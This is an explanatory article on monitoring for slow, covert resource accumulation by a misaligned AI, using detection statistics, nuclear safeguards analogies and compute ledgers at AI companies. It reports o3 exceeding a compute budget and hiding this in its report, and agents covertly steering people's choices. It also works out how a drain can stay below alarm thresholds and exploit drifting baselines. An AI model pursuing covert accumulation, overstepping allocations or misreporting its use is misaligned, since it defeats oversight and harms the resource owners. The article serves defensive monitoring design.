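# Detecting the Slow Accumulation of Resources by a Misaligned AI

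## What slow resource accumulation is and why it leaves traces

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and operators did not intend. One way it could gain power is slow accumulation, which means acquiring several kinds of resources in small amounts over months or years, so that no single step is large enough to draw attention. The resources are ordinary ones, namely computing power (compute), money, online accounts, help from people, and access to networks. Nearly all of them belong to someone else at the start, so an AI can gain them only by dealing with an owner, a seller or a victim. Those dealings leave traces, which are records or effects that stay with the other party. People monitoring for slow accumulation work from these traces, but a patient system's transactions may look much like everyone else's.

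An AI system can end up with a bad goal that nobody programmed. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes how this usually happens. Developers reward a model for outputs they approve of and penalise it for outputs they dislike, and the model generalises from those examples to values that may differ from the ones the developers intended. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib compare this to a puppy whose owner scolds it for urinating indoors, but that learns only not to do it in the living room. Another stage of training rewards the model for reaching checkable results in mathematics and code, which they think makes models both able and inclined to pursue objectives over long periods.

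### Why different goals lead to the same resources

The argument that such a system would seek resources is older than today's models. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute conference talk from March 2008, gives the example of a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More resources would help it play, so it also has a reason to break into other machines and take theirs, unless its goals tell against doing so. The reasoning extends beyond chess because, Omohundro claims, space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the talk, calls such tendencies "drives" and says they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

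The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this idea more precise in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which distinguishes two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a capable system need not share human values. The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate aims make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These aims include resource acquisition, self-preservation and better technology. Even an agent with a modest goal can have reason to acquire resources. One built to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to recheck its count, as long as this didn't require giving up anything it valued.

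That proviso matters here because Bostrom's most sweeping conclusions concern a superintelligence with no serious rivals. He grants that agents without an easy way to acquire resources may often find it not worth the investment, and that the same may hold for agents competing with others of similar power. An AI today is much closer to these cases, because owners guard what they have, purchases cost money, and an AI that is discovered may be deleted. So the argument supports expecting a misaligned AI that can plan to gather resources where the gain outweighs the investment and the risk, but it can't be used to estimate how often this would happen. Bostrom also warns that such an agent's specific actions are hard to predict even when its intermediate aims are not, which is a reason to monitor the resources themselves rather than rely on one predicted plan.

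Arbel and colleagues build on the same argument with their "resource constraint thesis". It holds that an AI with any goal needs assets such as money, energy and, above all, compute, because it cannot run without compute. They want to use this dependence as legal leverage over AI systems, but a monitor can also use it to decide where to look.

### Why gather quietly, and in many small holdings

*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, sets out the phases of how an AI takeover might go. Researchers build an AI that becomes good at improving itself, and it becomes far more capable. It then prepares covertly by making a robust long-term plan, pretending to be nice and, if necessary, escaping human control. It acts openly only after this preparation, because an AI that reveals its aims while it is still weak enough for people to switch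 off is likely to lose everything.

In this sequence, the covert phase comes after an enormous gain in ability. A system without that gain would, if anything, have more reason to stay quiet and need longer to prepare, though it would also be worse at hiding. The summary quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who disputes that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. If Davis is right, intelligence alone would not make an AI very powerful. It would depend more on outside resources, and so on transactions that other parties can record.

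Sources disagree about how long such an AI would wait. Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, argues that a hostile and highly advanced system might first spend years or even decades gathering resources, knowledge and influence. The essay *Can the AI afford to wait?* points out that further training and development will, by default, modify the AI, so a system that waits may lose the goals it was waiting to pursue. This gives a model that its developer keeps training a reason to act sooner, but the reason would be much weaker for a copy running elsewhere that nobody is modifying.

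A long wait also means that the AI cannot know what it will eventually need. It can hedge by acquiring many small holdings of different kinds that stay useful across many possible futures, so that it doesn't depend on any single plan or prediction. A modest balance, a few accounts in good standing, a rented server and a person who answers messages would each be somewhat useful whether the AI later had to move, buy something or persuade someone.

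Hedging across many holdings makes an accumulator less dependent on any one plan, but it also increases the number of outsiders who hold a piece of the evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an accumulator has ten independent holdings, each with a 30% chance of still being usable in five years and a 5% chance that somebody notices it and asks questions. There is then a 97% chance that at least one holding survives and a 40% chance that at least one is discovered. Real holdings would not be independent, which changes both figures. If a bank closes an account, the servers that account paid for are lost too, and an investigator who finds one holding can follow the payments to the next.

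### Three starting positions

Where the AI begins decides who holds that evidence.

An AI that its developer uses internally writes code and runs experiments, often on the same machines that train its successors. It can access large amounts of compute, and the developer holds nearly all the records. A rogue deployment, meaning a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, could exist entirely within the developer's data centres.

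An AI legitimately deployed in another institution, such as a bank or a ministry, has authorised access to that institution's databases, budgets and suppliers. The institution has the records of what the AI did there, and the company that supplies the model may have logs of the requests behind those actions.

An AI running outside anyone's control, on rented, bought or stolen machines, has to cover its own costs. Hosting companies, payment firms and online platforms each hold some records of its activity, but none of them has all the records or knows that the customer is an AI.

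*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, June 2026), from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, is the most developed attempt to turn these situations into something a monitor can use. It builds two threat models with a framework that security analysts use to profile intruders by their capabilities, infrastructure and victims. In the model titled "Power-Seeking Agent", an AI escapes its developer's control and accumulates compute, labour, money, energy or physical infrastructure. In the paper's illustrative story, a research agent inside a laboratory spends several weeks obtaining extra compute through requests that look legitimate and placing copies of itself on outside cloud machines. When researchers notice the abnormal consumption and try to isolate the system, several copies are already running elsewhere.

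The other model, "Institutional Compromise", does not require the AI to escape. A defence ministry deploys an AI to manage supplies. Over six months the system reroutes stock and makes purchases that depart from what commanders intended, while giving justifications that satisfy its overseers. According to the paper, infrastructure traces will probably help less here because all of the system's access is authorised, so detection depends on judging whether its behaviour still serves the institution. The paper also describes a transition between the two models, in which a deployed system begins to acquire unauthorised compute, network access or financial instruments and so starts to leave traces with outsiders. In a slow accumulation, that transition could be as small as one purchase.

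Drawing on a literature review and 14 expert interviews, Bollinger and colleagues judged in June 2026 that the power-seeking model required abilities that AI systems had not fully demonstrated, though the gap was narrowing rapidly, and that the institutional compromise model required no new abilities. They acknowledge that they had no confirmed case on which to validate either model. Both are best read as organised accounts of what experts expect, and the time spans in their stories are invented rather than measured.

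### Five resources and who keeps the records

Each of the five resources has a counterparty, the person or organisation on the other side of the dealing.

| Resource | Counterparty | What the counterparty typically keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The developer's own computing team, a cloud company, or a company that sells access to a model | Job logs, hours of use, bills, a log of requests |
| Money | A bank, payment company or cryptocurrency exchange | Transactions, the account holder's details, logins |
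| Accounts | The platform or e-mail provider | Sign-up details, network addresses, activity |
| Human help | The person who helps, and the freelance or messaging platform | Messages, contracts, payments, and the person's own memory |
| Network access | The institution's network team, an internet provider, the operator of the site at the far end | Names looked up, connection times, volumes of data |

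Compute is the hardest of these to do without. One cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that a frontier-capable model needs at least eight to sixteen specialised processors. An agent can avoid owning them by running its control software on a laptop and buying inference, which is the running of a trained model to produce outputs. It then sends a request to the model provider at each step of its reasoning, and the provider can log these requests. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent could produce more than 5 million tokens (word fragments) of output a day, at a cost of around $75. That comes to about $27,000 a year, which is a lot for a private person but would not stand out in a company's cloud bill.

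A complete record can also carry the wrong name. Banks try to prevent this with know-your-customer checks, which require them to establish who a customer is and who is behind the account. Arbel and colleagues call the AI equivalent "thin identity", meaning a reliable link between each of an AI's actions and a human principal. They expect AI systems whose actions could incur liability to obscure that link, and point out that starting another copy of a model is vastly easier than stealing a person's identity.

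The coverage also has gaps. The victim of a theft never agreed to a transaction and may not be looking for one. Some model providers let business customers turn off logging of inputs and outputs. An agent that runs a freely downloadable model on hardware its operator controls has no billing relationship with anyone, and Bollinger and colleagues estimate that this arrangement leaves almost no traces visible from outside. Several of their interviewees thought that models small enough for consumer hardware reasoned too poorly to be a near-term threat, but that assessment will become less accurate as small models improve.

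### The records of one purchase

A hypothetical freight company uses an AI agent to match invoices with payments, and the agent can charge small software purchases to a company card. One night, without being told to, it rents a server for $40 a month.

The agent's reasoning runs on a model provider's machines, so the provider logs a series of requests at that hour. The freight company's own software logs each tool the agent used. To reach the hosting company's website, the agent's machine looks up the site's address, and the service that answers the lookup can keep the site's name and the time. The hosting company opens an account and stores a contact name, an e-mail address, a card number and the network address used to sign up. The e-mail provider stores the hosting company's confirmation message. The card issuer records the merchant, amount and time, and the charge appears in the freight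 company's books at the end of the month. Once the account is open, the hosting company meters the server's running time and traffic, and the card charge repeats every month.

Six organisations now hold records of one $40 server purchase, and none has an obvious reason to object. The hosting company sees a customer who pays on time, and the card issuer sees a small charge at an ordinary merchant. Only the freight company could find out that no employee ordered a server, and someone there would have to ask.

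### Baseline, threshold, false alarm and time to detection

Suppose the freight company does have a monitor that checks its total monthly spending on cloud services. The baseline is the normal level and variation of the measured quantity, which here is an average of $2,000 a month, with a typical month within $150 of that. The threshold is the value at which the monitor raises an alarm. If the company sets it at $2,400, the monitor will almost never raise one, with or without the agent's server.

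The company could lower the threshold to $2,050, but it would then get many false alarms. If the monthly totals follow a bell curve, the monitor would go off in more than a third of innocent months and in just under half of the months that include the server. Staff who investigated every alarm would mostly find nothing and would soon stop investigating. Counting suppliers the company has never paid before works better. If a normal month has only one or two, the hosting company stands out as a new name however small its bill is.

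A monitor looks for a signature, which is a trace or pattern of traces that is more likely under accumulation than under ordinary activity. A hosting charge alone is a weak signature, since plenty of freight companies rent servers. A hosting charge together with a sign-up from the agent's own machine, for a server that no employee remembers ordering, is much stronger. Security teams have long preferred signatures of known threats to general alarms for anything unusual. A security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues, about years of attempts to flag abnormal server and browser behaviour automatically, "we never really succeeded at that". Signatures for slow accumulation are hard to write because analysts normally base them on past cases, and the authors had no confirmed case to work from.

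Time to detection runs from the first unauthorised act to its discovery by someone able to respond. For the freight company, it starts when the agent signs up for the server, some weeks before the charge reaches the books. The e-mail provider's storing the confirmation message does not count as detection, because nobody has yet understood what the message shows. If the company reviews its subscriptions once a year, the server could run for up to twelve months and cost $480. A weekly list of new suppliers would cut that time to days, provided that whoever reads the list thinks a $40 charge is worth questioning.

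## Setting an alarm: how rate, noise and time limit detection

The freight company could find its agent's $40 server because the purchase put a new name in the books. Many gains would add no new name. For example, an agent that runs a few extra jobs on machines its employer already rents only slightly increases a total that varies anyway. Since the 1950s, statisticians have worked on finding a small, steady excess in noisy readings, mostly for factories. Their results give a rough idea of how much such an agent could take before setting off an alarm.

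We call the excess a drain, whatever the resource. A monitor reads one quantity each day, such as hours of computing, and subtracts the baseline. On a day with no drain, the remainder is noise with a standard deviation of s, the typical size of a day's departure from the baseline. We assume for now that the noise follows a bell curve and is independent, so one day's error doesn't help predict the next day's. The owner will accept one false alarm in ten years, or 3,650 days.

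A fixed daily threshold then has to be about 3.46s above the baseline. A drain of 1s a day sets off the alarm only when noise adds at least another 2.46s. This takes about 140 days on average, and the accumulator has about 140s by then. With a drain of 0.1s a day, the wait is about 2,500 days. The method is slow because it checks each reading separately, so even a hundred slightly high days in a row don't set off the alarm.

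### Page's running total

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a test that carries the evidence forward. Engineers call it the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k), with an alarm when S_t passes h

Here x_t is the reading on day t minus the baseline, k is an allowance that the monitor subtracts every day, and h is the alarm height. On days without a drain, x_t averages zero, so the total tends to fall by k a day until it reaches zero. It can't go lower, so a long quiet period can't build up a negative total that a later drain would first have to cancel. A drain larger than k a day makes the total climb.

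Suppose k is 0.5s and the readings over five days are 1.2s, 0.3s, 1.9s, 0.8s and 1.4s. The running total goes to 0.7s, 0.5s, 1.9s, 2.2s and 3.1s. None of these readings exceeds a daily threshold of 3.46s, but the total is already a little under halfway to an alarm height of, say, 7s.

The best allowance is half the drain the monitor is meant to find. A reading above that halfway point is more likely with the drain than without it, and one below it is less likely. With this choice, S_t is, up to a scaling factor, a running total of the evidence for a drain.

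Raising h makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, studied how good this trade-off can be. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, explains that he treated the starting time of the change as unknown and judged a test by its worst case. The monitor fixes the shortest acceptable average time between false alarms, then looks for the rule with the smallest average delay, assuming that the drain begins at the least favourable moment and after the least favourable readings. For Page's test, the least favourable moment is when the total is at zero.

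Lorden proved that when false alarms are very rare, Page's test has nearly the shortest delay any rule can achieve. That delay is approximately log γ / D, where γ is the average time between false alarms and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much a day's readings with the drain differ statistically from a day's readings without it. For a shift of d in bell-curve noise, D equals d²/(2s²). According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a survey of the field, the mathematician George Moustakides later showed that the test is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion.

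Because of the logarithm, making false alarms rarer adds little delay to the detection of a large drain. Going from one false alarm in ten years to one in a hundred years delays the discovery of a 1s drain by less than five days. But halving the drain makes D four times smaller and the delay roughly four times longer.

Lorden's formula assumes that the drain stays the same size while false alarms become rarer. For a drain of 0.01s a day and a γ of 3,650 days, it gives a delay of about 450 years. That can't be right, because the alarm would go off by chance about every ten years. A patient accumulator would be in this range, so the calculation needs different formulas.

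### Three drains and one alarm

Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, studied an adversary who knows how often the monitor accepts a false alarm and chooses the size of the drain accordingly. They treated the accumulated readings as Brownian motion, a random walk in continuous time, because exact formulas exist for that case. Let d be the daily drain and h the alarm height, both in units of s, and let a = d × h. For a test tuned to the drain:

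average time to a false alarm = (2/d²)(e^a − a − 1)

average delay = (2/d²)(e^(−a) + a − 1)

The first formula fixes a, and the second then gives the delay. For a drain of 0.1s a day, 2/d² is 200. A false alarm every 3,650 days therefore requires e^a − a − 1 = 18.25, which gives a = 3.107. The delay is 200 × (0.045 + 2.107), or about 430 days. The same steps for a drain ten times larger and one ten times smaller give these results:

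| Drain per day | a | Alarm height h | Average delay, running total | Taken by then | Average delay, daily threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1s | 7.51 | 7.5s | 13 days | 13s | 140 days |
| 0.1s | 3.11 | 31s | 430 days | 43s | 2,500 days |
| 0.01s | 0.55 | 55s | 2,530 days | 25s | 3,500 days |

Because readings are daily, the total usually jumps a little past h instead of landing exactly on it. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) proved that for bell-curve noise this overshoot vanishes as the drain shrinks, so the formulas are most reliable for the small drains that matter here. For the 1s drain, the alarm height would need some adjustment, but 13 days is still about right.

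In the bottom row, the alarm goes off after 2,530 days (about seven years) on average with the drain and after 3,650 days without it, so the drain makes alarms only about 1.4 times as frequent. For the 1s drain the ratio is about 280. When the total reaches h, the recent readings are e^a times likelier under a drain than under noise alone. That factor is more than 1,800 for the largest drain, about 22 for the middle one and 1.7 for the smallest. Even 1.7 overstates the evidence, because the test has in effect picked the starting date that makes the readings look most suspicious. An investigator learns almost nothing from an alarm for the smallest drain. If she finds no obvious cause and resets the monitor, the drain continues, and the true time to detection is longer than the table suggests.

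The amount taken rises and then falls as the drain gets smaller. By the formulas, the worst case for the owner lies between the rows, at a drain of about 0.055s a day, which takes about 46s over some 840 days. Ramtin and colleagues showed in 2025 that this maximum grows as the square root of the time between false alarms. Here it is about 0.77s × √γ. An owner who accepts one false alarm a year, and investigates it properly, limits the worst case to about 15s. One who accepts only one in a century allows about 147s. An owner who can check ten times as many alarms can therefore cut the worst loss by roughly two thirds, although a company with 1,000 such monitors would already be checking 100 false alarms a year at the ten-year setting.

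All of this assumes that the monitor's designer knows the size of the drain, which in practice she won't. The Brownian approximation also covers a badly tuned test, and under it, tuning for a drain smaller than the one expected is safer. A test tuned to 0.1s takes about 32 days to find a 1s drain, instead of 13, but its average loss before the alarm never exceeds about 48s for any steady drain. A test tuned to 1s takes about 1,250 days to find a 0.1s drain, by which time the loss is 125s.

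The freight company's monthly cloud spending has a standard deviation (s) of about $150, so a $40 server is a drain of 0.27s a month. At one false alarm in ten years, checking each month separately would take about 60 months to find the server. A running total would take about 31 months, by which time the company would have paid about $1,260. The weekly list of new suppliers would still find the server years sooner.

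### The square-root law

An auditor who looks back over a whole period at once instead wants to know how much could be missing from T days of records without any test being able to detect it.

A steady drain of d a day removes a total of A = d × T over T days. The noise grows more slowly because independent daily errors partly cancel, so the sum of T of them has a standard deviation of s√T. The missing total is therefore A/(s√T) standard deviations of the noise. If the drain stays hidden only while this ratio is at or below a fixed level, the largest total that can stay hidden grows in proportion to √T. At a level of one standard deviation, that total is about 19s after one year and 60s after ten.

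A more sophisticated test than adding up the readings would not solve the auditor's problem. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) provides the proof, which was developed for radio. Alice wants to send Bob a message while a warden, Willie, listens and tries to decide whether she is transmitting. If α is the probability of a false alarm and β is the probability of a missed detection, random guessing gives α + β = 1 and a perfect test gives 0. For any test, α + β is at least 1 − √(D/2), where D is the divergence used in Lorden's formula, now taken over the whole set of readings.

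Divergence simply adds up over independent readings. With a steady drain each day contributes d²/2s², so T days contribute A²/(2Ts²), and the bound becomes

α + β ≥ 1 − A/(2s√T)

Over ten years, a hidden total of 12s leaves α + β at 0.9 or more, which is barely better than guessing. If the total grows faster than √T, the ratio A/(s√T) rises without limit, and even the simple sum is eventually enough to detect the drain. A fixed daily drain grows in proportion to T, so with perfect records it will eventually be detectable.

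In the radio version, Alice has to lower her transmitting power in proportion to 1/√n as the number n of signals she sends goes up. The number of bits she can get across grows as √n. If she tries to send more than that order of magnitude, either Willie almost surely detects her or Bob can't read the message reliably. Bash and colleagues point out that her capacity in the usual sense, bits per signal, is zero in the long run. An accumulator under the square-root law would likewise get more in total by taking longer, but its safe daily rate over ten years would be only about a third of its safe daily rate over one year, which makes waiting less worthwhile if it has other drawbacks.

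The law was also found independently in steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside innocent files. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker considered someone who hides a message across a large batch of files while an opponent pools the evidence from all of them. The amount that could be hidden safely grew only as the square root of the number of files. Ker was surprised to find that in many situations the hider should not spread the message over all the files, so a monitor can't assume that a drain will be even. *The Square Root Law of Steganographic Capacity* (2008) reports experiments on single images of varying size, using three real hiding methods and four detection methods, and the results followed the law closely.

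Laboratory images are a favourable case. Business records are rarely independent from one day to the next, since a busy Monday tends to come before a busy Tuesday. Correlation that fades within days or weeks makes detection only somewhat harder. If 90% of each day's departure from the baseline carries over to the next day, the hidden total over a long period is about 4.4 times as large, but it still grows as √T. Page's test can also be adapted to correlated readings, though the monitor needs to know how each reading depends on the earlier ones. The statistician T. L. Lai extended the theory to dependent readings in 1998, and *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of his work, states that the test remains close to optimal under certain conditions.

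### Errors that last

Errors that never fade are much more serious because they don't cancel. If a meter reads 1% low every day, the missing 1% adds up as steadily as a drain would.

The baseline itself is the commonest source of such an error. Suppose that the monitor learned its baseline by averaging N clean days. The average is off by about s/√N, and the monitor then subtracts the same wrong number from every later reading. Over T days that mistake adds up to T × s/√N, so the uncertainty in the total is no longer s√T but

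s × √(T + T²/N)

While T is much smaller than N, the first term dominates and the square-root law holds. The two terms are equal when T = N, so a baseline from one year of records supports about one year of averaging. Beyond that, the second term dominates and the amount that can stay hidden grows in proportion to T.

With a one-year baseline (N = 365), the uncertainty over ten years is about 200s, compared with 60s if the baseline were known perfectly. A drain of 0.05s a day would take 182s over the ten years. That is three standard deviations with the perfect baseline, but only 0.9 with the one-year baseline. More years of monitoring would hardly help, because the auditor can't tell a small drain from a baseline estimate that was slightly too low.

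Radio theorists have reached the same conclusion. ZivariFard, Wang and Ashikhmin (2026), in *From Classical to Quantum Channels*, list the known ways around the square-root law, including a warden who is unsure of the channel's normal statistics. He expects a mix of several possible noise patterns when nobody is transmitting, and a transmission can fall within that mix. Alice can then send at a constant rate, so the hidden total grows in proportion to time.

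Someone designing a monitor can start from the detection delay she is prepared to accept. *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution* (Mei, 2006) reverses the usual problem in this way. The designer first fixes how quickly the test must find a particular drain, then makes false alarms as rare as possible without knowing the baseline exactly.

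A baseline that updates itself is worse than one that is uncertain. Many monitors compare each day with a recent average to follow ordinary growth. With a 90-day average and a drain of 0.1s a day, the full 0.1s is visible on the first day. After 45 days half of it has entered the average, and after 90 days all of it has, so the monitor treats the drain as normal. The visible excess over those 90 days totals about 4.5s, far below the alarm height of 31s in the table. After that, the monitor raises alarms about as often as it would with no drain, although the drain totals 365s over ten years.

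Freezing the baseline avoids this, but the business keeps changing, so legitimate growth will soon look like a drain. Freezing also doesn't help if the AI was already drawing on the resource when the records began, because there is no change to find. To catch that, the monitor would need a separate record of how much use there should have been, such as a list of the jobs people requested.

### Accounting for plutonium

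Nuclear inspectors have dealt with both kinds of error for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert material from civilian plants to weapons. Its target amount is the "significant quantity", which *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (2009) describes as the amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be excluded. For plutonium this is 8 kg. *Unsafeguardable Enriching Uranium and Reprocessing Spent Fuel* gives the time limit as one month for unirradiated plutonium in a form that could go directly into a weapon.

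Critics dispute whether 8 kg is low enough. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a bomb needs between 1 and 6 kg of weapon-grade plutonium, depending on the builder's skill and the size of the explosion. Still, inspectors have a definite amount to look for. There is no agreed equivalent for slow accumulation by an AI, so a designer can't say whether a loss of 46s is tolerable.

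At a reactor, the accounting is fairly easy because the fuel comes in large, separate pieces, and detecting a missing one doesn't require statistics. *Nu Tools* (2021) describes how inspectors count the fuel assemblies that go in, compare them with what comes out, and rely on seals and cameras in between. Accounting is harder at bulk plants, such as those that dissolve spent fuel and separate out the plutonium, because the material is in liquids and powders that staff can measure but not count.

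Such a plant draws up a balance for each period. It takes the opening stock, adds what came in, and subtracts what went out and the closing stock. The result is the "material unaccounted for", which would be zero with perfect measurements and no theft. In practice it never is, so inspectors have to decide whether it is larger than measurement error would explain. They distinguish abrupt diversion, in which someone removes a large amount in a short time, from protracted diversion, in which someone removes the same amount gradually.

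A simplified example with invented error rates shows how different the two are. A very large plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and draws up 50 weekly balances of 160 kg each. Each balance has a random error of 1%, or 1.6 kg. The instruments also have a calibration error of typically 0.5%, or 0.8 kg a week, always in the same direction. The example leaves out errors in measuring what is still inside the pipes at the end of each week.

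If someone removes 8 kg in one week, that week's balance is off by more than four standard deviations, which triggers the alarm immediately. Spread over a year, the same loss is 0.16 kg a week, a tenth of the weekly random error. Over 50 weeks, the random errors add up to 11 kg and the calibration error to 40 kg, for a combined uncertainty of about 42 kg. For a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm to have a 95% chance of detecting a loss, the loss must be at least 3.3 times that uncertainty, or 137 kg (17 significant quantities).

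Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the best-known case against relying on such balances in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington research group. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* calls the paper seminal and says Miller blamed the weakness of safeguards at bulk plants on both technical and political obstacles. The technical obstacle is that measurement error grows roughly in proportion to the amount of material processed, while the significant quantity stays at 8 kg however large the plant is.

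One reply to this criticism is near-real-time accounting, in which the plant draws up balances weekly or more often instead of yearly and runs sequential tests such as Page's on the results. The practical difficulty is measuring material still in the process. An article in the IAEA Bulletin (1990) predicted that automation would make this material less accessible to inspectors and discussed new procedures for taking stock of it.

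In the invented plant, frequent balances reveal the abrupt theft within a week, whereas a yearly balance would have hidden it within the 42 kg of uncertainty. They help little with the protracted theft, because dividing the year into 50 parts does not reduce the calibration error. Better calibration helps more. If staff recalibrated every month against an independent standard, the new errors each month would partly cancel, and the smallest loss detectable at the same odds would fall from 137 kg to about 53 kg. Even perfect calibration would only reduce it to 37 kg. So Miller's critics have a good answer on speed of detection but only a partial one on slow theft from a plant this large.

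*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes another option that inspectors have when material is in storage. They make quick, rough measurements of many containers to catch someone who takes a lot from a few, and precise measurements of a random sample to catch someone who takes a little from many. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a detection probability of 90–95%.

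Suppose a store has 1,000 containers of 2 kg each. A thief who empties four of them gets 8 kg, and inspectors who want a 90% chance of opening at least one empty container must check about 440. A thief who takes 20 g from each of 400 containers also gets 8 kg, and a rough measurement will not detect it. But 40% of the containers are now short, so five random checks have a 92% chance of including at least one, provided the instrument can detect a 1% shortage. Spreading the theft means that inspectors need far fewer checks but a much more precise instrument. The same would apply to computing jobs if a reviewer could reliably establish whether anyone had asked for a job picked at random.

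## Watching compute inside an AI company

A reviewer can only establish whether anyone asked for a computing job if the company recorded the request. Inside an AI company, most of the work runs on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic that AI models need. A compute ledger is a complete account of what those accelerators did and who wanted it done. It works like the balance that a plutonium plant draws up, with accelerator-hours in place of kilograms, and it has four steps:

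1. List every accelerator, including those under repair or in storage, and check the list against purchase records and the machines actually in the racks.
2. Match each accelerator's hours to a job, each job to an approval, and each approval to a named person who can explain what the job was for.
3. Compare those hours with readings of power and utilisation (how busy each chip was), taken by equipment that AI agents can't alter.
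4. Investigate whatever remains, starting with the hours that recur.

The third step catches work that never went through the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, but it needs power readings from individual machines, not just the whole site. Suppose an accelerator draws 100 watts when idle and 700 when busy. If 1,000 supposedly idle accelerators are in fact working, they add 0.6 megawatts. At a site where 100,000 busy accelerators draw 70 megawatts, a site-wide meter with a 1% error could be off by 0.7 megawatts and would miss them. Readings from each machine would show 700 watts where the scheduler lists no job, a difference large enough to see without statistics.

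### An unexplained 1%

A hypothetical AI company with 100,000 accelerators has 2.4 million accelerator-hours to account for each day. It matches 90% of them to approved jobs and confirms from power readings that another 9% were idle or under repair. The remaining 1% is 24,000 accelerator-hours a day, equivalent to 1,000 accelerators running day and night.

Much of such a remainder would probably have an innocent explanation:

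| Scheduler | Power reading | Approval | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job running | Busy | Names someone who has left | Nobody stopped an old experiment |
| Nothing running | Busy | None | Engineers were testing the hardware |
| Job running | Idle | In order | The job crashed without releasing its machines |
| Job running | Busy | Covers fewer hours | The experiment overran |

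If all of the remainder were illicit use, it could support a large operation. An expert told Bollinger and colleagues that running a frontier-capable model takes at least eight to sixteen processors. At that minimum, 1,000 accelerators could hold roughly 60 to 125 copies. Each copy can serve many agents at once, because accelerators process requests in batches.

The number of agents that the unexplained 1% could run depends on the model and the hardware. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours on a mathematical problem. The agents generated 130 billion tokens, or about 41 a second each. At that rate, if an accelerator produces 100 tokens a second, the unexplained 1% could keep about 2,400 agents running. The figure of 100 tokens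 a second is an assumption that could be wrong by a factor of ten either way.

A patient AI could get by with far less compute. One copy on 16 accelerators would use 0.016% of the fleet. Suppose the daily remainder has a standard deviation of 100 accelerators. A running total like Page's, tuned for this drain and set to give one false alarm in ten years, would take about 230 days on average to detect the extra 16. Even this estimate assumes the company knows the normal remainder exactly and the copy started after the records began.

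Checking individual accelerator-hours is quicker. If the 16 accelerators are in the remainder, they make up 1.6% of it, so an investigator who checks 143 randomly chosen hours from the remainder has a 90% chance of picking at least one of theirs. Sampling from the whole fleet would take about 14,400 checks for the same chance. The ledger therefore cuts the number of checks by a factor of about 100, provided that she can recognise an unauthorised job.

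This check helps much less if the extra work runs inside an approved job. Approved jobs in this example occupy 90,000 accelerators, so diverting 2% of their hours would free the equivalent of 1,800 accelerators, more than the unexplained remainder. The company also can't rely on an agent's own report of its compute use. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* describes a test in which Apollo Research gave o3 a strict budget of 100 units of computing for an urgent task. The model raised the allocation for one process to 500 and concealed the change in its report.

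An independent meter would have caught that. A reviewer could also rerun a sample of approved jobs on separate machines to check whether they needed all the hours they used. A fivefold excess would be obvious, but an excess of 2% would not, because two legitimate runs of the same experiment can easily differ by that much.

### Jobs that agents start

Agents at an AI developer start experiments as part of their assigned work, so a computing job that no person started is routine there, though it would be suspicious in most workplaces. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August 2026. If each agent started one job a day and a person spent five minutes checking each job, checking them all would take more than 300 full-time staff.

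It is more practical for a person to approve a project with a budget of accelerator-hours and let agents start jobs within it. The ledger then matches each job to a project, and the person named on the project answers for the total. This gives the agents some freedom, and Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report how much, including how much compute agents can allocate to experiments at their own discretion. An AI could accumulate compute within that amount without anyone's approval, so the figure also indicates how much the second step of the ledger could miss.

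The person named on a job may have approved it without wanting or understanding it, so human approval is weaker evidence than it looks. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents were covertly assigned to favour one option, and the people they advised chose that option 86% of the time.

Normal use also varies widely and changes fast. One experiment may need a single chip for an hour, and the next may need thousands for weeks. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code had risen a hundredfold in six months, or about 19% a week if growth was steady. With growth that fast, neither a fixed baseline nor one that updates itself would reveal a slow diversion of compute.

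Despite all this, an AI company is better placed than anyone else to watch for slow accumulation. It holds the job logs, approvals, power readings, staff lists and agent transcripts, and can combine them without needing anything from a bank or hosting company. It can also ask the person named on a job what it is for, and stop the job if the answer is unsatisfactory.

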